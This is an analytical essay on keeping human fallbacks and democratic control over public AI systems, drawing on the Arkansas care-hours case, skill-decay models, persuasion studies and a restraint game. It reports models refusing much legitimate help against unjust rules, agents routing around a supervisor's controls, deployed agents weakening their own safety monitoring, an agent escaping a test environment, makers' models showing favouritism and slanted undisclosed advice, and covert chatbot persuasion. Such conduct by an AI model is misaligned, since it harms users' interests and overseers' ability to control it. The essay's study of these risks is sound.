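Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), which represented some of the recipients, reported that 47% of people on the programme lost hours. One of them, a bedridden 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, had her hours cut from 46 a week to 35. Seven recipients later sued, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). During the lawsuit, the recipients' lawyers discovered that some of the cuts were mistakes caused by the vendor setting up the tool incorrectly.

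One recipient wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by a person. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody at the state could explain why this recipient's hours had fallen.

By then the state had stopped using the nurses' method, and the method no longer had a legal basis. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says on its website that it had merged two older care programmes into a new one, which the federal government approved on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an "objective tool". The old programmes' approvals expired when the new one took effect.

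In February 2017 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, stopped the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours. On 14 May 2018 he ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change, and barred it from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The department had 15 months between the two orders to prepare another method in case it lost, but it had none ready.

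The department instead brought the algorithm back. Three days after the ruling, it took an emergency rule containing the same method to a committee of legislators, citing "imminent peril" to public health and a possible loss of federal money. The committee approved the rule, and the next day the department told the court that it was now complying with the order.

At a hearing on 23 May, the official who had signed the justification testified that she knew of no facts establishing the peril, and that people already on the programme would not lose federal funding. Another official knew of no request to the federal government for a different method. Griffen called it "a manufactured emergency, emergency by design", suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. Most of this account comes from the state's chief justice, Kemp (2019), in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*. He thought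 the contempt finding was right and complained that his colleagues had left out the facts behind it.

The department then did ask, and on 12 June a federal official replied that Arkansas could not let nurses allocate hours at their discretion, and that the federal agency "would not approve a subjective methodology". Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, objected that the official was answering a "very short and slanted" letter, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. He said federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic assessment. Meanwhile, the department had 870 unprocessed applications, and 1,360 of the 8,800 people on the programme were overdue for their yearly assessment.

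The federal refusal was a real obstacle, but the department sought it only after losing in court, when a refusal would help its case. With a backlog and no fallback, officials could present the algorithm as the only way to keep care going, and the legislators on the committee accepted that. A man named Miller, whose hours the algorithm had cut, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that he didn't want to delay other people's services, but he didn't want the state to assess them with this method either.

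In 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the court reasoned that Griffen had barred the method only until the department "properly promulgated" it, and that the emergency rule met the legal requirements for emergency rules. By then a final rule had replaced the emergency rule, and the injunction was no longer in effect.

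The state dropped RUGs after 2018 and replaced it with another system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who fought both, reports that the new system also used algorithms and found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. The recipient who had asked for a person's judgement was still assessed by a formula.

A department planning such a change could ask the federal government to approve the new method and a named fallback in the same application. If Arkansas had done this, federal officials might still have refused to let nurses decide freely. But the state would have learned this while the old programmes were still running, and could have looked for a fallback that officials would accept.

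### Skills that fade

Even if Arkansas's nurses had been allowed to go back to setting people's care hours, they would have been returning to a task they hadn't done for more than two years. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects measurements of how people's skills change when a machine does the work, and bases a mathematical model on them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI tool that helps to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Within about three months of the tool's introduction, the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so something else may explain part of the fall.

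Students can lose skills even faster, or fail to gain them. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students unrestricted use of GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions, and those students later scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints but no answers did not have this effect. This suggests that how people use the tool matters at least as much as whether they have it.

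The model of Park and colleagues has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- H is how capable people are at a task without AI.
- D is the share of the work they delegate to AI.
- K is how capable the AI is, which stays fixed.

People's capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already know something (H). α sets the speed of learning, and ε, which is 0.01, lets people who have forgotten everything start again very slowly. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, and β sets its speed.

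Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here D̄ is the average level of delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues delegate, and γ and δ are the respective strengths of these effects. Delegation reinforces itself, because people who delegate get worse at the work and so have more reason to delegate.

As long as K is below 1, people can settle in one of two stable conditions, either fully capable and delegating nothing, or incapable and delegating everything. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps to see which they would reach. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. Capability dropped most steeply at a K of about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. Changing the other settings moved this threshold between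 about 0.82 and 0.92.

They then made people do a fixed share of the work without AI, with K at 0.90.

| Share of work without AI | Capability at the end | Change from no requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | +37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | +92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | +163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | +232% |

Park and colleagues emphasise that with one AI-free day in a five-day week, people keep 92% more capability than they otherwise would. But they still end up with less than a third of their full capability. An institution that needed its staff to retain even half would have to keep about 40% of the work free of AI.

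Unplanned interruptions have a similar effect. In simulations, capability ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. A very reliable system may therefore leave its operator with the weakest fallback.

### How far to trust the threshold

Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis, which seems right because they estimated each of four forgetting rates from a single measurement, and any curve with one adjustable number can fit a single measurement. Some of their conversions are also loose. In an older study, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness in a simulator, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38% loss of capability. They also say that pilots' motor skills held up well, but according to the title of one of the two studies they cite for this, automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

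The larger test uses 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits these scores closely (R² = 0.946), but most of them predate generative AI, and they may have fallen for other reasons, including the pandemic and curriculum changes. The data do not show a sudden collapse at a threshold.

The result also depends on the simulated people's starting capability, which is about 0.8. A less skilled workforce might collapse at a lower K. Nobody in the model plans ahead. People delegate because the AI is better or because their colleagues delegate, whereas a real employer can foresee the loss and pay for practice.

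If the threshold is real, AI has passed it. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI system's score on professional tests by an expert's, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. Test scores probably overstate how well a model would handle a real benefits claim, though by less each year.

The estimates of recovery are a muddle. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. Their main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units at the standard setting, and their supplement gives about 2,000 to get from nothing to half of full capability. Solving their own equation for that second case, with no delegation and α at 0.05, gives

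[ln(0.51 / 0.50) − ln(0.01 / 1)] / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units

This is a long time, but far less than 2,000 units. More than half of it, about 50 units, is spent reaching the first tenth of full capability. Staff who had kept that tenth would need only 42 units to reach half. If the learning part of the model is roughly right, retaining even a little skill saves a lot of time, whether or not the threshold exists.

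Having staff check an AI system's work may not be enough to preserve their ability to do that work without it. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect diagnoses from an AI. A caseworker who spends the day approving a model's recommendations may look like a fallback on the staff list but be unable to decide a claim alone. US aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by advising airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low.

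### Contracts

Contracts can also keep an organisation in a project it might otherwise leave. Pi and colleagues think Google employees' protests over Project Nimbus were ineffective partly because a contract clause reportedly prevents the company from withdrawing, and partly because of its business interests.

A customer can have good reasons for such a clause. A hospital would not want its supplier to switch off the software that schedules operations because the supplier's staff disliked a new health minister. But a long notice period could protect the hospital by giving it time to find a replacement, while still letting the supplier leave.

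The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires something like this of banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must document, test and review an exit plan. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service.

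The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch suppliers. As adopted, it lets suppliers require at most two months' notice and normally gives them 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if they can justify the delay on technical grounds. From January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching.

These laws address only some of the obstacles to leaving. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) notes that an essential public service changing its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, transfer large amounts of data, replace its identity and monitoring services, redo any fine-tuning of its models, and retrain its staff. Tran calls the practical alternatives that remain after a commitment to a technology "retained option value", and a government can have hardly any of these left even when it has full legal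 authority over a service.

DORA and the Data Act were also written for the customers of technology companies, and a bank can satisfy both by moving from one AI supplier to another. That doesn't help someone who objects to any model judging their loan application. A public body could put a stricter term in its own contracts, allowing it to end the service without penalty if a court, a council or a vote of the people affected rejects the system. The supplier would have to keep the service going for a few months if the public body asked, and hand over the case records in a form that staff can read without the supplier's software. Suppliers would probably charge more for accepting that risk, but the public body could at least learn from the price how much its right to stop matters to the supplier.

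### Taking the system out

A single chatbot is easy to remove. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) considers a harder case, a system of many AI agents that divide up the work, share what they learn and fix one another's failures. In the paper's example, some agents plan delivery routes, others check them, and others send out the vehicles. Every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it.

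Then, as the agents improve, the checking agents start to save routes that worked before, and the repair agents learn to restore broken connections. The next time the supervisor withholds routes into a region, vehicles go there anyway, using the saved routes. No agent has broken a rule, and the old control still operates, but it no longer keeps vehicles out of the region.

The same could happen in a benefits office that had rejected fraud scoring and deleted the scoring model. An agent that prepares files may have saved last month's scores, and the agent that handles payments may keep reading them. A repair agent might treat a missing score as a fault and estimate one from similar claimants. The office would also have to delete every copy of the scores and anything the agents had worked out from them.

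Han and Boyle describe four places where a supervisor might step in: the routes by which information reaches each agent, the evidence the system accepts, the records it shares, and the point at which a record becomes an action. Blocking one of these prevents an unwanted effect only while the effect depends on it. In their example, the supervisor does best with a check at the last point, so that no vehicle leaves without a current permission for its region. The benefits office could likewise require a caseworker's written reason, dated after the ban, before any person or system suspends a payment. Saved scores could still influence that caseworker, so the office would have to delete them too.

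Removing a component can also make things worse. Han and Boyle warn that disabling verification can both lower a system's performance and increase dangerous behaviour. If the office's fraud model also caught forged identity documents, removing it would expose honest claimants to people claiming in their names. Someone has to find out everything a component does before removing it.

Their standard for a reversible system is that, at every stage of its growth, some authorised intervention keeps the banned effect rare while necessary services continue above a set minimum. Turning everything off falls short because it stops those services too. They suggest keeping a record of what each control blocks and the assumptions it depends on, and rechecking that record before every update. This is a proposal for research and they have run no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well such checks would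 find a hidden route in a large system. An office with simpler software could start keeping the record now with little effort.

### Whether the human process is better

The process that a fallback restores may have been bad too. Pi and colleagues report that Arkansas officials called their algorithm "much more objective" than the nurses, whose assessments they considered prone to favouritism. When nurses have wide leeway, two people with the same needs can indeed get different hours of care because different nurses visited them. Without an algorithm to adjust their assessments, England's teachers would have nearly doubled the share of top A-level grades. People are also slow, as Australia's welfare officials were before Robodebt.

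But those officials were slow partly because they made the enquiries that Robodebt left out. Staff in Idaho who reviewed the formula's care budgets by hand raised most of them. A vendor's error in a formula also affects everyone with the same condition, while a careless nurse harms only the people on one round.

By "objectivity", officials may also mean deciding without empathy. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners of algorithms liked automation because the people who used to decide had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut hours of care. A department trying to save money sees that empathy as a fault in its nurses, but for a person who needs help getting out of bed, it may be the reason to send a nurse. The Arkansas lawsuit was decided on public notice, so no court ruled on whether the nurses or the algorithm judged people's needs more accurately.

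A fallback can differ from the old process. Nurses could work from a published scale and give written reasons whenever they depart from it. This would limit favouritism and still let them respond to something the questionnaire missed. Federal officials might find this easier to approve than discretion alone.

An institution could also collect the missing evidence as it goes, by sending a random sample of cases to staff who never see the model's output. The staff would get practice, and an auditor could compare the two sets of decisions. The sample has to be random because staff who get only difficult cases will look slower and less accurate than they are.

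### What a fallback costs

Park and colleagues estimate that productivity falls by about 20% on AI-free days. That estimate can hold only where AI speeds up the work slightly. Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a day, and a caseworker can decide 50 with the model or 10 without it. With the model, the office needs 20 caseworkers. If it does 20% of the cases by hand, it needs 20 people for those and 16 for the rest, which is 80% more staff. As AI improves, doing the same share of cases by hand requires a steadily larger increase in staff.

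A small specialist team needs far fewer extra staff. Two people working entirely by hand would decide 20 of the 1,000 cases and raise the total staff from 20 to about 22. They couldn't run the office alone, but they could train the others, so the office would avoid the slow process of rebuilding the skill from nothing.

To judge whether a fallback is worth having, an office can compare its yearly cost with the loss it would probably prevent. If F is the yearly cost, q the chance of having to stop the system in a given year, and W and R the losses from a stop without and with the fallback, it pays when

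F < q × (W − R)

Suppose 300 eligible people apply each month for support worth $1,000 a month. The office has to stop using its model and needs 18 months to hire and train staff to replace it. Existing claimants keep receiving the same monthly payment, but new applicants wait. By the time the office catches up, they have missed ½ × 300 × 18² = 48,600 monthly payments, worth $48.6 million. With a fallback that takes over in two months, they miss 600 payments, worth $0.6 million, which is $48 million less. If the chance of a stop is 5% a year, the fallback prevents an expected loss of $2.4 million a year, so it would be worth paying $1 million a year for. At that price, it would break even if the chance of a stop were about 2% a year.

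The loss grows with the square of the delay, because new people keep joining the queue. A cheap fallback that only halved the delay, to nine months, would therefore prevent three-quarters of the loss.

The answer depends on how the office counts harm. If it later paid all the arrears, and the hardship of waiting came to a fifth of the sums involved, the expected saving would fall to $480,000 a year and the $1 million fallback would not seem worth the money. The formula also leaves out the value of an unused fallback. As in the game between the translator and the platform, a good alternative can win concessions because the other side knows it exists.

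An office that considers only its own budget will usually spend too little on a fallback, because it pays for the fallback every year while claimants bear most of the loss if the system is shut down badly. Arkansas paid $460,000 to settle with three plaintiffs, and Johnson and colleagues note that hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing. They recommend that owners of algorithms plan and budget for when the algorithm is no longer in use. Few owners will do so unless required to, and a council could make the fallback a condition of the system's permit.

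### A week without the system

A written fallback plan can be years out of date without anybody noticing. The office can test its fallback by scheduling a period in which staff decide every new case without the model, its old scores or anything built on them.

Working without the model for a week each year would reveal missing passwords, forgotten procedures, expired legal approvals and other systems that nobody realised depend on the model. A week is too short to show whether a backlog keeps growing, so one district could work without the model for three months while the others keep using it. The office should decide beforehand what counts as passing, for example that urgent applicants get a decision within three days and that an independent check finds no more errors than usual. To make sure nobody loses money because their case fell in the test, the office could run the model on the same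 cases afterwards and pay whichever amount was higher.

An operator that wants to keep its system has a reason to do badly when the alternative is tested, so an outside inspector should choose the dates and watch the work. A failed test could bar the office from giving the model any new tasks until the office passes. It shouldn't end the system at once, because claimants would then suffer for the office's neglect. The results should be public before the council votes on renewal.

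Arkansas could have run such a week in the spring of 2017, after the first court order. It would have had to ask federal officials whether nurses could set the hours, and when they said no, it would have had a year to find another method.

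## How AI can influence the vote on its own use

Suppose the council has tested its fallback, published the results and asked benefit claimants to vote on whether to keep the model. Before they vote, some claimants will ask a chatbot what the model does. The council may use AI to summarise claimants' comments, and councillors may ask an AI assistant what it would cost to stop using the model. If one company supplies the chatbot, the assistant and the benefits model, its products will influence the decision on whether the council keeps buying from it.

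People already use AI to decide how to vote in elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes US voters who asked AI to research their ballot and even to choose a candidate. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite figures showing that in late September 2026 only about 0.51% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But a vote on a benefits model would get far less news coverage than a national election, so claimants would have fewer other sources of information.

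| Stage | What AI might do | How it could tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| First information | Answer questions about the system | Leave out errors or lost appeals |
| The ballot | Draft the question and the options | Describe the human alternative vaguely |
| Personal advice | Help someone decide how to vote | Lean towards AI, or towards one company |
| Public comments | Sort and summarise objections | Turn objections to any use of AI into requests for repairs |
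| Advice to officials | Estimate what stopping would cost | Make the fallback look worse than it is |
| The count | Predict or add up preferences | Produce a total that nobody can check |

### Advice that leans towards a company or towards AI

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models are more lenient toward the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompts, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. They then compared each company's models on stories about that company and stories about the others, allowing for some stories being worse than others.

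On Finke and Casper's scale of favouritism, 0 means none and 1 means the most possible. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. They could not tell whether the other four companies had intended the favouritism in their models. The newest model from each of those four showed the least, which may mean that favouritism is falling or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

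These effects are small, and a claimant could not detect them in one conversation. They could still matter if thousands of claimants asked the same company's chatbot about a system the company had built.

A chatbot from another company would avoid that conflict, but it might favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI options first. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), however, found no consistent preference between algorithms and human experts. A general bias towards AI is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would affect advice on whether a caseworker or a model should assess claims.

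In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied advice more directly. They asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, including 20 about how far people should trust or rely on AI. First they made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they either asked it to argue for a given side or presented it with a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through.

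All six models could argue for either side at close to full strength, but they differed a great deal when the user wanted help. On public policy, three mostly followed the user's view, one pushed the side it had picked, and two reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Across all the questions, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when it conflicted with the model's pick, compared with 16% when it matched. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

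AI companies test for political balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), for example, describes a test of whether a model treats opposing views with equal depth. Pradhan and colleagues liken such tests to their own requests for arguments. Every model handled those requests well, so a model can pass this kind of test and still give slanted advice.

This suggests that claimants could take a simple precaution by asking for the strongest case for keeping the system and the strongest case for ending it in separate conversations, rather than asking what they should do. The precaution may not always work, because Pradhan and colleagues used only one English wording for each kind of request and had other models score the answers.

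### How much AI can change people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

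In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

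AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people largely could not tell which claims were false. This is a particular problem when people vote on a complicated system, because a supplier's chatbot could make dozens of claims about error rates in 15 minutes, and few claimants could check them.

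But Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and let people get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
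- Another had an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

At the end, the researchers asked participants about paying everyone $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes. The single open conversation had moved opinion by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert argument had moved it by about 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On a fuller set of three questions, the covert argument had a detectable but tiny effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

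The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Four in ten people in that group never encountered its message, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. It changed few minds when it did raise the subject. People also rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it.

Neither study involved a vote on AI. The covert result is less reassuring for such a vote than it looks, because basic income rarely came up in ordinary conversations, whereas a benefits office's own assistant would regularly discuss the benefits system. In another test, closer to this case, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced picture of it. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect, and 0.10 remained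 three weeks later. An operator's chatbot that asked claimants for their opinion of the system would have a similar opportunity to influence them.

Claimants may be harder to persuade than the people in these studies, because they know from experience what the system did to their payments. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic partly because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. The operator's opponents can also use AI, and if both sides have equally good models, some of the persuasion may cancel out.

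Even small effects can matter in a close vote. In Hawaii's 1996 vote on a constitutional convention, yes votes outnumbered no votes, but the lead would have changed hands if 0.6% of those voters had switched sides. Persuasion probably matters most in the last few days before a vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the covert experiment, people who had talked about a suitable subject within a day of the final survey showed about three times the average effect, though they may have differed from the others in other ways.

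Covert persuasion could also damage a vote without changing the result, because the losing side would have good reason to think the operator had cheated. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion measures whether opinions change, not whether people consider the practice legitimate.

### Feeling heard and still losing

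Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase it. The 181 participants voted on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage. Before voting, about half spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. A separately chosen group, also about half, saw a display of other participants arranged by how likely each was to support the proposal, and could listen to recordings of their experiences. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them.

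The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust in the process or their willingness to go along with the result. Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Their willingness to comply rose by 0.34, which could be chance (p = 0.06). Support for the policies barely changed.

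The display raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had invested more in the process and so took losing harder.

On this evidence, feeling heard by an AI interviewer is unlikely to make claimants vote for a system they dislike. Seeing other people's reasons might make them resist the system less after losing the vote. That is good if the vote was fair, but more worrying if the council only consults people and decides for itself, because the consultation could reduce opposition without giving anyone power.

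The experiment also showed how easily someone could abuse such a display. The recordings were real, but to make the results believable, the researchers chose which participants to show so that average support matched the outcome they had already decided on. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real", but felt reassured after hearing their own recording among the others. This gives some support to the worry about legitimacy laundering, although an experiment on 181 paid volunteers with nothing at stake can't show how claimants would react.

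A council might also be tempted to use AI predictions in place of votes. Fulay and colleagues' system predicted people's positions with 82% accuracy from their interviews. If every mistake counted an opponent as a supporter, 41% support would appear to be 59%. Participants mostly wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions, and people to make the final decision.

### Asking AI for help against a rule

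People may want AI's help to resist a system as well as to vote on it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how models respond when someone asks for help breaking a rule that does not deserve obedience. They used AI to write 1,290 cases and sent them to 18 model versions from seven families. In some cases the rule was sound. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. In 130 cases, the authority was a digital platform or another system that enforces rules by algorithm.

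When the rule did not deserve obedience, the models gave no usable help in 75.4% of replies. They refused outright or offered sympathy and lawful alternatives. Excluding requests that needed dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system, the figure was still 59.6%. In more than half of the replies about bad rules, the models discussed whether the rule was defensible, but they often refused anyway.

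One good argument for this caution is that a model has only the user's account of the rule, and someone who wants to break a sound rule can describe it as unjust. Grok 4, the most helpful model, helped with 58.0% of the requests to break bad rules but also with 33.5% of the requests to break sound ones. The least helpful version, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, helped with 7.7% of the requests about bad rules. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which the injustice was obvious, whereas people usually disagree about whether a benefits model is unjust. An AI company would also have great power if its products decided which public rules people should obey.

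Pattison and colleagues' results matter more for informal refusal than for a formal vote. Their cases included coordinated refusal, such as warehouse workers who won't use a scheduling system that removes their breaks. But the researchers deliberately left out requests to draft a complaint or find a lawyer, so their results don't show that models obstruct lawful campaigns.

They also worry that people now privately ask chatbots about bad rules. People used to ask in public forums, where others with the same problem could find the answers. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software might get excellent advice from a chatbot and never learn that hundreds of others had asked the same thing.

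### What AI can do for people who want a system gone

AI can also make organising much cheaper. A claimant who struggles with official letters can use it to understand a decision and draft an appeal. A small group can use it to translate leaflets, prepare questions for councillors and check the operator's arithmetic. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer opponents.

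Finding patterns across cases may be the most valuable use of AI. Robodebt's appeals manager said nobody could read the 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. A language model could now sort a year's decisions in hours. Only about 60 a year questioned income averaging, so a person would need to read only those and any others the model picked out by mistake.

That would not have helped campaigners at the time, because most of those rulings were private. Better analysis makes publication more useful, so a council should publish its appeal rulings and test results in a form that software can read, with personal details removed.

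AI makes objections easy to draft, but if a council receives 20,000 polished and very similar ones, officials may treat them as the work of one campaign. Organisers could ask each person to add a detail that only they know, such as the date their payment changed and what they went without.

### Keeping the decision independent

Every vote attracts persuasion from people with a stake in the result, as in the well-funded campaign against Michigan's constitutional convention. The rules for a vote on an AI system can't prevent this, but they can aim to ensure that everyone can see and answer the operator's arguments, and that the operator controls neither the official information nor the count.

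Every claimant should get a short guide that does not come from the operator. One side could write the case for keeping the system, the other could write the case for ending it, and an independent auditor could supply the error rates, lost appeals and fallback results. Humans should write and sign the guide. It should arrive shortly before voting starts, because persuasion fades. Claimants who can't easily read it should be able to phone someone.

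The operator's assistant should not bring up the vote. If a claimant asks about it, the assistant should give the date and a link to the guide. Auditors could check this fairly easily. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so auditors who held 100 ordinary test conversations with a similar chatbot would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one such remark. The test accounts would have to look like those of real claimants, or the operator could treat them differently. Slight favouritism of the kind Finke and Casper measured would be much harder to find.

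Disclosure is worth requiring, but it will not protect voters by itself. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive, although most people believed the labels. It is more useful to tell auditors and opponents what instructions the operator gave its assistant about the vote, because they can test the assistant and reply to its claims. Finke and Casper also suggest that developers train models to disclose conflicts of interest.

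Developers' election policies would probably not protect a vote on the use of an AI system. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes its efforts to measure and prevent political bias before the US midterms and other major elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* supports a bill against deceptive AI content about candidates for federal office. A local vote on whether to use an AI model for benefits has no candidates, and the model's developer may have a direct financial interest in the result.

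The contested system should take no part in its own review, though reviewers can run it to test it. It should not choose the cases that auditors check, summarise complaints about itself, estimate the cost of its removal or brief the councillors who will decide. Some deployed AI agents have weakened the safety monitoring around them, so reviewers should keep a copy of the system's records where the system can't alter it.

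The product's underlying model may also be part of the council's email, search and word-processing software, so this ban should cover the model as well as the product's name. The operator should list everywhere the council uses that model. Replacing it with a competitor's model could introduce the opposite bias, especially if the competitor hopes to win the contract. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers working on political topics to use models from more than one company, or none, and reviewers could do the same.

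A council that received 20,000 comments might reasonably use AI to sort them. People should read a random sample of 400 alongside the AI's labels. If the AI had mislabelled 10% of the comments, the sample would contain about 40 mistakes, enough to show whether they mostly favoured one side. Each person should also be able to see and correct the council's classification of their comment, as participants could when Fulay and colleagues' display placed them wrongly.

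The vote should use paper ballots, and people who don't work for the operator should count them while representatives of both sides watch. Human officials can also distort a count, as the disputes over blank ballots in Maryland and Hawaii showed, but paper lets the losing side ask someone else for a recount. If 5,000 claimants vote and each counter checks 300 ballots an hour, ten people can finish in under two hours.

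## Refusing advanced AI when competitors continue

A country that refuses the most capable AI may become weaker, because a rival that continues could gain an economic or military advantage over it. A city that votes out its benefits model doesn't have this problem, since it is no weaker if the next city keeps one. Companies do have it with their competitors. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

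### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain AI development or race ahead. The numbers show how much each country values each outcome.

| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Country A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other restrains at 3, a race between both at 2, and restraining alone at 0. If q is the chance that the other country restrains, restraining is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is above two-thirds. Two governments that want mutual restraint will still race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back.

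Inspection can change this. Suppose inspectors have a chance v of catching a country that races secretly, early enough for the other to resume racing and avoid falling behind. Both then get 2. Restraint is now the better choice when

q > 2(1 − v) / (3 − v)

Each country needs to be only 40% confident in the other if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and about 18% confident if they catch 80%.

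Inspection matters even more if racing alone is the best outcome, worth 5 instead of 3. Without inspection, each country would then race whatever it expected the other to do. If inspectors catch 80% of cheating, a country does better to hold back when it thinks the other is more than 22% likely to do the same. If they catch less than a third, it does better to race even if it is certain the other will hold back.

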